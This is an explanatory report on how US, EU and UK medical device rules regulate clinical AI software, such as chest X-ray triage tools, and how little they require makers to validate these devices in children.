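# Medical device regulation of clinical AI and the validation it requires in children

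## AI software as a medical device, and children as a patient group

Clinical AI is software that uses a model learned from data, such as a large collection of past scans, to help health professionals diagnose or treat patients. Most countries regulate it as a medical device, under the same laws as thermometers and pacemakers, and its maker must show that it works for its intended patients. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which calls such products AI-enabled devices. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, counted 952 entries on the agency's public list in November 2024, the oldest from 1995 and about three-quarters in radiology. Most of the evidence behind such devices comes from adults. Children's bodies differ from those of adults and from one another, and it is often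 hard to find out whether anyone tested a given device on children.

### When software becomes a medical device

Annalise Enterprise, from the Sydney company Annalise-AI, is a typical AI-enabled device. It checks chest X-rays for five findings, including pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). When it detects features of one, it notifies the hospital's image system so that a radiologist can read the study sooner. It never moves a study down the list, and a clinician must still read every image.

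US law classifies this software as a device because of its purpose. *Definitions; generally*, in the U.S. Code, defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its treatment or prevention. Unlike a drug, a device does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body. The FDA explains in its guidance on decision support that an activity monitor that measures physiological parameters is not a medical device if nobody intends or markets it for a medical purpose. A claim that it detects disease would bring the same sensor under the law.

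In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion has four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a test or sensor. It must work on medical information of the kind found in records and guidelines, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the basis for them independently. Software that analyses chest X-rays fails the first condition, however carefully a radiologist checks its output. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), compared two cases in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. If software drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules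 against it. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains under FDA oversight. The guidance is not binding, but the condition about images is in the statute.

The maker's intentions also determine which patients the device is for. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations, equates intended use with the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Labels, advertisements, sales talk and the product's design can be evidence of that intent. In practice, the intended use describes what the device does in general, and the indications for use add the condition and the patients. The FDA (2025) cleared Annalise Enterprise with indications that cover patients aged 22 or older.

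A doctor who runs the software on a 15-year-old's X-ray therefore uses it off-label, meaning on patients or for purposes outside its authorised indications. US law generally leaves that choice to the clinician. It also gives the maker some protection. Under the federal rule, an authorised device does not gain a new intended use solely because its maker knows that health professionals use it in an unauthorised way. Annalise-AI would not need to seek authorisation for teenagers just because it knew that children's hospitals run its product on them, but it could need to if it advertised the product for them.

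### How makers measure performance

The model inside such software gives each X-ray a score for each finding, and the software raises a flag when the score passes a cut-off, called the operating point. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device does not flag. Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. For pneumothorax, Annalise Enterprise had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 88.2% at an operating point of 0.200, compared with 90.7% and 96.7% at 0.400. Among 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without, the lower cut-off would miss 29 cases and raise 118 false alarms, while the higher one would miss 93 and raise 33.

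The FDA (2025) cleared ChestView US, a product of the French company Gleamer, in February 2025. The software uses two operating points at once, drawing a dotted box around a possible finding and a solid box around a more certain one. For nodules, small rounded spots in the lung, the stricter operating point raises specificity from 95.6% to 99.4% but lowers sensitivity from 82.9% to 48.2%.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well a model ranks patients across all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Annalise Enterprise scored 0.984 for pneumothorax. A high AUC does not guarantee that any particular cut-off suits the patients at hand, which matters when those patients are children.

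Some devices draw an outline, around the heart or a tumour for instance, and for these the usual measure is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the expert's outline)

If the model marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 120 and they share 90, the score is (2 × 90) ÷ (100 + 120), or about 0.82. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0.

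All these figures require a reference standard, the best available truth against which to judge the output. For Annalise Enterprise, two US board-certified radiologists labelled each test image independently of the device, and a third settled any disagreement.

In device regulation, validation is evidence that the finished device does what its maker intends in the intended patients. Machine-learning engineers use the word differently. In the public summary the FDA released for SmartChest, another chest X-ray triage product, the "validation set" is a batch of images used to tune the model during development. Validation in the regulatory sense came later, from two studies of 300 US cases each, at sites other than the four French institutions that had supplied the training images.

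Validation measures how a device performs in a particular group of patients. The 3,252 cases in the main Annalise Enterprise test came from people aged 22 and over, with average ages between 62 and 67 in the four groups tested. An AUC of 0.984 from this test measures performance in adults and provides no estimate for children.

### How a model learned from adults can fail on a child

Engineers train an image model by comparing its output with the labels on example images and adjusting its internal weights to reduce the errors. The trained model relies on statistical patterns that separated diseased from healthy patients in those examples. Annalise-AI used more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies for training. Even a dataset of that size does not ensure that a model will work on patients whose healthy anatomy looks different from anything in the dataset.

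The thymus, a gland in the upper chest, is large in infancy and shrinks later. On a normal baby's X-ray, it can widen the shadow between the lungs. ChestView US marks enlargement of that region as abnormal, which is reasonable in the adults for whom the FDA cleared it. A model that had learned the pattern only from adults could flag a healthy infant. It could also miss a disease whose childhood form was rare or absent in the training images.

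A device can also fail in children at its operating point, and a study that reported only the AUC would not reveal this. Suppose that every child scores 0.1 lower than a comparable adult. This shift does not change how the children rank against each other, so the AUC among children stays the same. But at a cut-off of 0.3, the device misses every sick child whose adult counterpart would have scored between 0.3 and 0.4.

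Makers already warn of such effects among adults. Annalise-AI tested its software's detection of vertebral compression fractures (collapsed bones of the spine) only on images of patients sitting or standing, and it cautions in the indications that performance may differ in patients lying on their backs. The change from an adult to an infant is larger than this change in position.

A model may give no sign that an image is unlike those it was trained on, since it can compute a score for a newborn's X-ray as readily as for an elderly adult's. Makers can add a separate check. SmartChest returns "NOT PROCESSED" when a patient's age falls outside its indications, and ChestView US returns "OUT OF SCOPE" for examinations outside its own. This prevents a misleading result but leaves the child without the device's help. Determining whether the model would have worked on that child requires evidence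 from children or a sound argument from other evidence.

### Children as several populations

A device that works on teenagers may fail on newborns. FDA's general guidance, *Premarket Assessment of Pediatric Medical Devices* (2014), divides pediatric patients into four age bands. The age cutoffs on FDA's current web page, *Pediatric Medical Devices*, differ slightly.

| Band | 2014 guidance | Current web page |
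|---|---|---|
| Newborn (neonate) | Birth to 1 month | First 28 days of life |
| Infant | Over 1 month to 2 years | 29 days to under 2 years |
| Child | Over 2 to 12 years | 2 to under 12 years |
| Adolescent | Over 12 through 21 years | 12 through 21 years |

In both versions, the last age band ends the day before the 22nd birthday. The guidance also identifies groups that do not follow the table's age bands, such as newborns under 2.5 kg, those under 1.5 kg, and preadolescents of roughly 11 to 13. A premature baby of 1.5 kg and a 21-year-old of 75 kg are both paediatric patients under this scheme, although the 21-year-old weighs fifty times as much.

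The FDA calls the age limits "somewhat arbitrary" and says that weight, body size, physiological and neurological development, and coordination may often be better guides than age. It repeated this point when a commenter asked what would happen to devices already on sale with an upper age limit of 18. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that a few makers of AI-enabled devices give size limits on their labels, such as "over 10 kg and 110 cm", instead of an age range or alongside one.

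The relevant differences between age bands depend on the device. For needles that reach the bloodstream through bone, the FDA describes a study that had to account for bone density and needle depth at different ages, and for growth plates, the zones near the ends of children's bones where growth takes place. For X-ray software, the relevant differences are in how the image looks. Growth plates matter here too, because a model trained on adult skeletons has no examples of normal growth plates. The FDA therefore advises makers to name the groups they mean and not to pool all children into one.

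### Who counts as a child

The device limit of 22 is high by the standards of medicine. The FDA justifies it by the effect a device may have on a growing adolescent and the effect of growth on the device. That reasoning fits an implant, which a patient can outgrow, better than it fits software that analyses a single X-ray. Other US rules set lower age limits. For prescription drugs, the FDA's *Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1994) defines the paediatric population as "birth to 16 years". For research, FDA regulations define a child as anyone below the legal age of consent to the study's procedures in the place where the study is conducted, which may be 18, 19 or 21 depending on the state.

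One 19-year-old therefore has several statuses at once, and the three chest X-ray products add to the confusion.

| Rule or product | Limit | Status of a 19-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Under 22 | Paediatric patient, adolescent band |
| US drug labelling rule of 1994 | Birth to 16 years | Adult |
| US rules on consent to research | Local age of consent | Adult where that age is 18 or 19, child where it is 21 |
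| Annalise Enterprise | 22 or older | Outside the indications |
| SmartChest | 18 or older | Inside, as a "transitional adolescent" |
| ChestView US | "Adults only", no age given | Unclear |

In most of the United States, an 18- to 21-year-old can sign the consent form for a study alone and still count as a paediatric patient in its results. The SmartChest indications deal with this overlap by describing the age group as adolescents "treated like adults". Counts of paediatric devices are also hard to interpret without the age limit used. Zapotoczny and colleagues counted only patients up to 17 as paediatric, so a product for people aged 18 and over is an adult device in their figures but partly a paediatric one by the FDA's definition.

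### The gap between lawful use and public evidence

A company can lawfully sell an AI-enabled device, and a hospital can use it on children, without any public evidence that anyone tested it on them. Sometimes this use is off-label because the maker has limited the indications to adults. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that the indications for more than half of the listed devices do not mention age, which leaves it unclear whether they cover children. US regulations on device labelling, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. Under non-binding guidance, the FDA counts a general indication as paediatric use where it anticipates considerable use in children. For devices labelled for "all ages", Zapotoczny and colleagues found no clinical trial numbers with which to check whether children took part in validation. The FDA's reviewers may have had evidence that the public record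 omits, but it would be in confidential files that paediatricians choosing software cannot see.

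## How US rules admit AI devices and where they ask about children

Public evidence about children is scarce partly because US law seldom requires device makers to produce any. The FDA judges a device for the uses and patients that the maker proposes. The amount of evidence it requires depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar product is already on sale. Section 515A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires some information about children before approval, even when the maker intends the device only for adults, but it applies to very few AI-enabled devices.

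### The three risk classes

Class I contains low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Their makers must meet general controls, which include registering with the FDA, labelling products truthfully and reporting serious injuries, but can sell most of them without prior review. Class II contains moderate-risk devices, including most software that analyses scans. These must also meet special controls, which are FDA requirements for one type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III contains devices that sustain life, such as implanted pacemakers, and others whose risks general and special controls cannot adequately reduce.

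The law also puts a new device into class III automatically if it has no equivalent on the market, even when its risk is modest. AI software for a new task therefore starts in the highest class, and its maker has to ask the FDA to move it down.

### The three routes to market

Most makers avoid that problem by using the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Act. The maker chooses a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, and submits a description of its own device, the proposed labelling, a comparison of the two devices and any test results the comparison requires. The FDA "clears" the new device if it finds it "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, but does not reassess how well the predicate works. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and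 the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

The De Novo route is for a low-to-moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate. The maker describes the device and its risks, supplies test data and proposes controls for each risk. The FDA can grant the request only if it finds that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Granting it creates a new device type in class I or II, and later makers can use the first device as a predicate.

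Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for devices that stay in class III. The maker submits full reports of its studies and details of the device's design, manufacturing and labelling. The FDA must find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from the evidence on that device, without relying on equivalence to another product.

Under all three routes, the maker first chooses which patients the device is for. A company that wants to sell pneumothorax software for adults must show that it works in adults. The FDA has no general power to make the company also study children before the device goes on sale, although it can require paediatric studies of many new drugs.

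### How special controls bind later devices

In February 2018 the FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for ContaCT, software that searches scans of the brain's blood vessels for a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist. In doing so, the FDA created a new class II device type, triage software for radiology images, defined by task rather than by organ or disease. Later triage products for chest X-rays can therefore use the 510(k) route if they meet the type's special controls.

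Under those controls, the maker must test its software on enough cases from each important group of patients to estimate performance in that group. The regulation's examples include patients with associated diseases and images acquired in different ways, but no age bands. The label must describe the patients for whom the device is indicated and warn of situations in which it may fail, including for particular subpopulations. Because these duties depend on the intended patients, a maker whose indications start at age 22 needs no cases from children. If the indications covered all ages, the FDA could use the same control to require such cases.

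Other device types have much less demanding controls. For software that manages and processes medical images, the special controls are technical standards for image files and a test pattern for displays. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 268 AI-enabled devices under two product codes for this type. The standards do not affect which patients a maker tests, so evidence about age has to come from the comparison with the predicate or from the FDA reviewer's questions.

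### How a general indication passes from one device to the next

Suppose that in 2005 the FDA cleared a program that lets clinicians trace the heart by hand on an ultrasound image. Its indication is measuring heart volume and does not mention age. In 2020 a second company submits software that traces the heart automatically, using a learned model. The company names the older program as its predicate and copies the indication. Because the intended use is the same but the method differs, the company submits test results, all from images of adults, showing that the model's outlines closely match those of experts.

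If the FDA accepts the comparison, the new software's indication has no age limit, even though nobody has tested its model on a child. A third company can then cite that software as its predicate. The missing age limit mattered less for the first program because a clinician tracing a baby's heart could see its size and shape and adjust. A model trained on adults may not adjust in the same way. This chain is hypothetical, but Zapotoczny and colleagues consider the prevalence of 510(k) clearances consistent with manufacturers citing older devices without AI.

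An FDA reviewer can interrupt such a chain. When a new device uses different technology, the agency can ask for performance data on the patients covered by the indication, or the maker can agree to a narrower indication. The FDA can also require a warning on the label if it expects off-label use that could cause harm. But by law, it must judge intended use from the maker's proposed labelling, and the federal rule on 510(k) summaries calls for a description of the patient population only "where appropriate".

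The rules also require more justification for an indication that names children than for one that gives no age. If the predicate is indicated only for adults, a maker that adds newborns to its own device's indications must explain why the change does not affect safety or effectiveness. For an image model, that explanation is likely to require newborn images. A maker that copies a predicate's indication with no stated age does not have to explain any change.

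### Section 515A and its limits

Congress added Section 515A to the Act in 2007. Its information duty covers four kinds of submission, which the agency lists in FDA's *Providing Information about Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2014):

- applications for premarket approval;
- supplements to those applications, which makers file for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness;
- applications for a humanitarian device exemption, a route for devices that treat or diagnose rare conditions;
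- product development protocols, a little-used alternative to an ordinary PMA.

The applicant must describe any groups of children who have the disease or condition that the device is meant to treat, diagnose or cure, and state how many children are affected. This applies even if the applicant does not want a paediatric indication. The requirement does not apply to 510(k) or De Novo submissions.

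That leaves out nearly every AI-enabled device. The figures below are from Zapotoczny and colleagues' count of the FDA's list in November 2024.

| Route | AI-enabled entries | Median review time | Section 515A information required? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 510(k) | 925 (97.2%) | 134 days | No |
| De Novo | 23 (2.4%) | 264 days | No |
| PMA | 4 (0.4%) | 349 days | Yes |

The section covers even fewer entries than the last row shows. The FDA applies the duty only to submissions made from 10 April 2014, and one of the four PMA entries dates from 1995, so at most three of the 952 entries can have come with this information.

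The duty is also light where it does apply. Applicants need to supply only "readily available" information, which the FDA defines as information in the public domain that can be found through commonly used research resources. This includes published studies, government health statistics and hospital discharge databases, but not a company's sales records, consultation with paediatric experts, or data that an applicant could obtain only by running a new clinical study. An applicant that finds nothing can summarise how it searched. The FDA estimated that the task would take half an hour on average.

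In a hypothetical PMA for pneumothorax software, the applicant would estimate how many newborns, infants, older children and adolescents in the United States have a pneumothorax, but would not have to test the software on any child's X-ray. The FDA would then know how many children might benefit from such a device without knowing whether this one works for them.

The FDA uses the figures in annual reports to Congress and to identify unmet needs. It may also decide that they justify a warning against use in children if there is evidence of potential harm. But according to FDA guidance, this information alone is not enough to support a new paediatric indication, and applicants would generally need more data. Another part of Section 515A allows adult data to help support such an indication in some circumstances.

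If the duty were extended to 510(k) submissions, the FDA would therefore learn how many children have the conditions that AI-enabled devices detect, but the extension would not by itself produce any data on how well the devices perform in children.

### Decision support outside the device rules

Some clinical software avoids all three routes because it meets the four conditions of the 2016 exclusion for decision support, now in Section 520(o) of the Act. A program that matches a patient's diagnosis, test results and allergies to a published treatment guideline can qualify if it shows a doctor the basis for its suggestions. Under the current guidance, from January 2026, the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The agency also no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one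 option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. An app that gives a parent the same advice about a child's treatment does not qualify, even if it displays the guideline it relies on. However, a doctor in a hospital can use excluded software on a child although no FDA reviewer has examined whether its recommendations suit children.

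The exclusion does not cover software that analyzes images, so this software is still regulated as a device. This limit is consistent with the requirement that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor can check a guideline against the patient's record, but cannot readily trace how a model turned thousands of pixel values into a score of 0.31.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

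Generative AI produces new text or images, accepts open-ended questions and may give different answers to the same question. These features make it harder to test than software that scores each of five findings. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change any current requirement.

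The FDA suggests judging the risk of each software function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on this axis:

- information that does not direct an action, such as a risk score for a future heart problem;
- information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care;
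- action under a health professional's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is the harm that could result if someone relies on a wrong output. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Advice can also rank high on this axis. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, cites the FDA paper's example of advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose.

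The law firm Hall Render noted in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such advice less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links this concern to the independent-review condition in the decision support exclusion. The same concern would apply to a parent asking about a child.

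#### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to the evidence needed before sale, modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run benchmark tests, comparable to board exams, on the finished product and not just on the general-purpose model inside it. It would then confirm the results in clinical conditions. The options include tests on past patient data, shadow deployment (running the software in a working clinic without affecting care) and a prospective trial, which the FDA does not expect for every device.

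Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements from the paper, several of which could apply to children. The clinical knowledge element includes "special populations", the calculation element includes weight-based doses, and another element covers performance in demographic subgroups. But a maker could test weight-based dosing thoroughly and still learn little about whether its software recognises a serious illness in an infant. Children are not among the four main topics on the FDA's page for the paper, and the summaries by Arnold & Porter, Crowell & Moring and Hall Render do not mention them.

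The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a product in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory services to device makers that would save money under such a policy, but its argument has some merit for software that changes often.

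Monitoring is weaker for patients who make up a small share of users. Suppose clinicians review 200 outputs a month and 5% concern children, or about ten cases. If the error rate in children doubled from 5% to 10%, expected errors would rise from one every two months to one a month, and it could take a long time to distinguish that change from chance. Monitoring would need to sample children separately to protect them as well as it protects adults.

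#### What commenters wanted

Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the two axes as a guide to evidence and risk management but objected to using them to decide a device's class, predicate or route. It also asked for objective criteria for placing a device on each axis, and preferred tests of specific clinical tasks to broad claims of "competency".

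The Chamber's first objection matters for children because Section 515A would require makers of high-risk generative devices to supply information about affected children if the FDA sent the devices through premarket approval, but not if they entered through 510(k) or De Novo. The law firm Covington pointed out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not explained how its risk grid relates to the three existing classes.

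Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, argued in the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz thought the FDA should first explain how makers should set the design requirements that determine the pass marks. For a product meant for all ages, those requirements would have to specify whether good average performance is enough or the software must pass in each age band. Lenz also observed that the FDA has previously suggested accepting later data in place of earlier certainty, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

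Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade news site MedTech Dive that current monitoring standards are too loose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

#### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. But the consultancy Innolitics counts UpDoc as generative. UpDoc was cleared in December 2025 and uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to talk to patients. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which may explain why the department does not count it as generative.

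Several generative products can reach patients without premarket authorisation because the FDA has admitted them to a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from ordinary use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Other generative products have a breakthrough designation, which gives the maker closer contact with the FDA during development but does not permit it to sell the product. Harrison.ai announced in November 2026 that its software for drafting radiology reports had received this designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

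The large general-purpose models behind many generative products are already entering medicine through the ordinary 510(k) route. In September 2026, DeepHealth obtained clearance for chest X-ray software that is built on such a model and marks suspected abnormalities on the image (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Because the software came through 510(k), Section 515A did not require DeepHealth to tell the FDA how many children have the conditions it detects.

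## How EU and UK rules assess AI devices and what they say about children

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's main law on medical devices, requires a clinical evaluation of every device. A maker cannot get its chest X-ray software to market in the EU by comparing it with a predicate. For most diagnostic software, a notified body (a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess devices) must also approve the maker's evidence or procedures before sale. The Regulation requires a clearer statement of the intended patients than US law does, but the maker still chooses who those patients are. A company that sells its software only for adults does not have to test it on children. The EU AI Act will add duties about data from 2028, and the United Kingdom is rewriting its own device rules.

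### How Rule 11 sets the risk class

A European assessment starts from the device's intended purpose, the counterpart of the US intended use. The legal definition, which the Finnish medicines agency Fimea gives in *Intended purpose and classification*, covers the use that the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. As in the United States, advertising software made for adults to children's hospitals could therefore widen its intended purpose.

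Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 of the Regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

Read literally, the rule could put much software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any serious disease can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, interprets the rule more narrowly in its guidance, MDCG 2019-11. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced the current version. The guidance borrows an international framework that combines the patient's situation with the significance of the software's output.

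| Patient's situation | Output diagnoses or treats | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Under the framework, triage software such as Annalise Enterprise counts as driving clinical management. A large pneumothorax can kill within hours, so the situation is critical and the software would normally fall in class IIb. If the product also covers less urgent findings, the whole device takes the strictest class that applies to any of its uses.

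The wording of a manufacturer's claim about what its software does can move the product up a class. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted an example from the guidance in which software for diagnosing cancer falls in class III. A manufacturer has a better case for a lower class if it says its software marks lung nodules for a radiologist to examine than if it says the software diagnoses lung cancer.

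Rule 11 does not mention age. A paediatric claim could affect the class if a wrong output would be more dangerous in a child, as it might be for a premature baby on a ventilator. But software for adults and software for newborns can also be in the same class. The class determines how closely an outside body checks the evidence, but it does not determine whose scans the maker must use.

### What a notified body reviews

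The maker chooses a notified body and pays for the assessment. The body examines technical documentation and audits the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate, and the maker can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

The depth of this review depends on the class:

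- **Class III:** the notified body examines the documentation of every device.
- **Class IIb:** for most devices, it examines at least one representative device from each group with a similar purpose and technology.
- **Class IIa:** it examines at least one representative device from each broader category.
- **Class I:** the maker of ordinary software declares conformity itself, without a notified body.

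A company with several class IIa imaging products may therefore start selling one after the notified body has examined the file of another. The body must sample more files later, but a weak argument about children in an unsampled file could go unnoticed for some time. FDA reviewers, by contrast, see a submission for each new device that needs clearance.

Notified bodies can restrict a device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients, or require further clinical studies after release. If a maker claimed its device was suitable for all ages but had tested it only in adults, the notified body could limit the certificate to adults.

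Some software now on sale in the EU has not yet been through this process. Under the directives that preceded the Regulation, makers self-declared much of their software as class I. Products that moved to a higher class under Rule 11 can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their makers applied to a notified body by earlier deadlines and have not significantly changed the design or purpose.

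### Clinical evaluation in three parts

Clinical evaluation is the maker's assessment of whether the evidence shows that the device is safe and performs as claimed. The MDCG's 2020 guidance for software, MDCG 2020-1, divides it into three parts. Each part raises a different problem when a model trained on adults is used on children.

**Valid clinical association** means that the software's output corresponds to a real condition in a way that clinicians accept or research supports. Published literature can be enough to show this. It is easy to show for pneumothorax, because textbooks describe how air outside the lung looks on an X-ray. However, an association that holds in adults may fail in infants. For example, the thymus widens the chest shadow in healthy babies, so a wide shadow need not indicate disease.

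**Technical performance** is the software's ability to produce the intended output accurately, reliably and consistently from its input. The maker might test this on labelled images from several hospitals and types of X-ray machine. Images of newborns differ because staff often take the X-ray with a mobile machine while the baby lies in an incubator, and because tubes and wires may cross a chest only a few centimetres wide.

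**Clinical performance** is the software's ability to give clinically relevant results in its intended patients. The manufacturer shows it with sensitivity and specificity and with evidence that the output is useful in care, often using stored scans from past patients. For class III software, the Regulation generally requires, with exceptions, a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people.

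A device can pass the first two parts and still fail the third. The signs of pneumothorax may be valid in teenagers, and the software may process their images without error, yet an operating point chosen for adults may miss too many cases in teenagers. If a manufacturer claims that the device is suitable for teenagers, its file therefore needs a convincing account of clinical performance in that age group.

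A maker can base its evaluation on data from another company's device only if the two devices are equivalent. The equivalence test in Annex XIV is stricter than the comparison in a US 510(k). The devices must be used in "a similar population, including as regards age, anatomy and physiology", and the technical comparison includes their software algorithms. The maker must also have sufficient access to the other device's data.

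These conditions would obstruct the hypothetical chain of heart-tracing programs in which each maker copied an indication with no age limit. A company could use evidence from an adult program to support a product for infants only if it showed that the populations were similar, and infants differ from adults in all three respects. It would also struggle to argue that hand tracing and a learned model are equivalent technology.

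### What makers must state about their patients

The Regulation requires manufacturers to identify the intended patients in several documents. The instructions for use must, as appropriate, specify the "patient target group or groups". The technical documentation must describe the "intended patient population" and the conditions that the device diagnoses, treats or monitors. The plan for the clinical evaluation must contain "a clear specification of intended target groups". US indications, by comparison, often do not mention age.

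None of these provisions obliges a maker to include children. They oblige it to name its patients and then supply evidence that fits. The maker must justify the amount of clinical evidence it relies on, and that amount must suit the device and its intended purpose. For the chest X-ray software, the consequences depend on the claim:

- If the instructions limit the product to patients aged 22 or older, evidence from adults can be enough.
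- If they include adolescents, the maker needs data from adolescents or a sound argument that adult data apply to them.
- If they cover all ages, the file must also account for newborns, infants and younger children.
- If they refer only to "patients who need a chest X-ray", the notified body has grounds to ask for a clearer statement, because that phrase includes newborns.

The rules are weakest in the last case, because the Regulation does not define age bands for software or say how many children a study needs. The words "as appropriate" leave room for judgement, so one notified body might insist on an age range where another accepts a general description. The public cannot check the result for most class IIa and IIb software, because the Regulation requires a published summary of clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices.

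Since the late 2000s, EU law has required a company seeking authorisation for a new medicine to agree a plan for studying it in children, unless the European Medicines Agency waives or defers the studies. It has no equivalent requirement for medical devices of any class.

The Regulation does mention children elsewhere, in its safeguards for research on minors and in a rule on certain hazardous substances, including some chemicals that soften plastic. If a device containing these substances, such as some plastic tubing, is intended for treating children, its instructions must give information on the remaining risks to them. An AI model that reads children's X-rays is covered only by the general rules.

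One of those general rules, which matters for off-label use, requires makers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. They must reduce risks through design where possible, then add protective measures, and warn users about any remaining risks. The maker of an adult product can foresee that some hospital will use it on a 15-year-old. An age check such as SmartChest's would be a protective measure, and a contraindication in the instructions would be a warning. The maker can use either to address the risk without finding out how well the software works at 15.

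### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act of 2024 will apply to these products alongside the device Regulation. It classes an AI-enabled device as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. This criterion covers software in class IIa, IIb or III, including the chest X-ray product, but not class I software that the maker certifies itself.

#### Representative data and people under 18

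Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the data that developers use to train, tune and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers must also check the data for possible biases and gaps. These requirements go further than device law, which concentrates on the finished product.

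The intended purpose still determines which data count as representative, so for an adult product they are data from adults. For an all-ages product, the article gives a notified body a firm basis for asking how many children were in the training data, but it sets no minimum. If 5% of a general hospital's patients are children and one in fifty of those children is a newborn, a training set of 100,000 X-rays that mirrors the hospital would contain 5,000 X-rays of children, including only 100 of newborns. It would represent the hospital's patients accurately but might still teach the model little about newborns.

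The amended Act may make such gaps easier to investigate. It widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). EU privacy law strictly protects health data, including children's scans. The change could help a developer that already holds such scans compare error rates by age, but it does not require hospitals to supply them.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires providers (those who develop a system or sell it under their own name) to consider whether a system, given its intended purpose, is likely to harm "persons under the age of 18". This age limit is lower than the FDA's, so the provision does not cover a 19-year-old.

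The provider of an all-ages product would have to consider matters such as a higher rate of missed disease in infants. The provider of an adult product cannot rely on its intended purpose alone to exclude children, because Article 9 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. However, the duty is to consider the effect on children and manage the risk, so a provider can comply without running a study in children if it has other good grounds for its conclusion.

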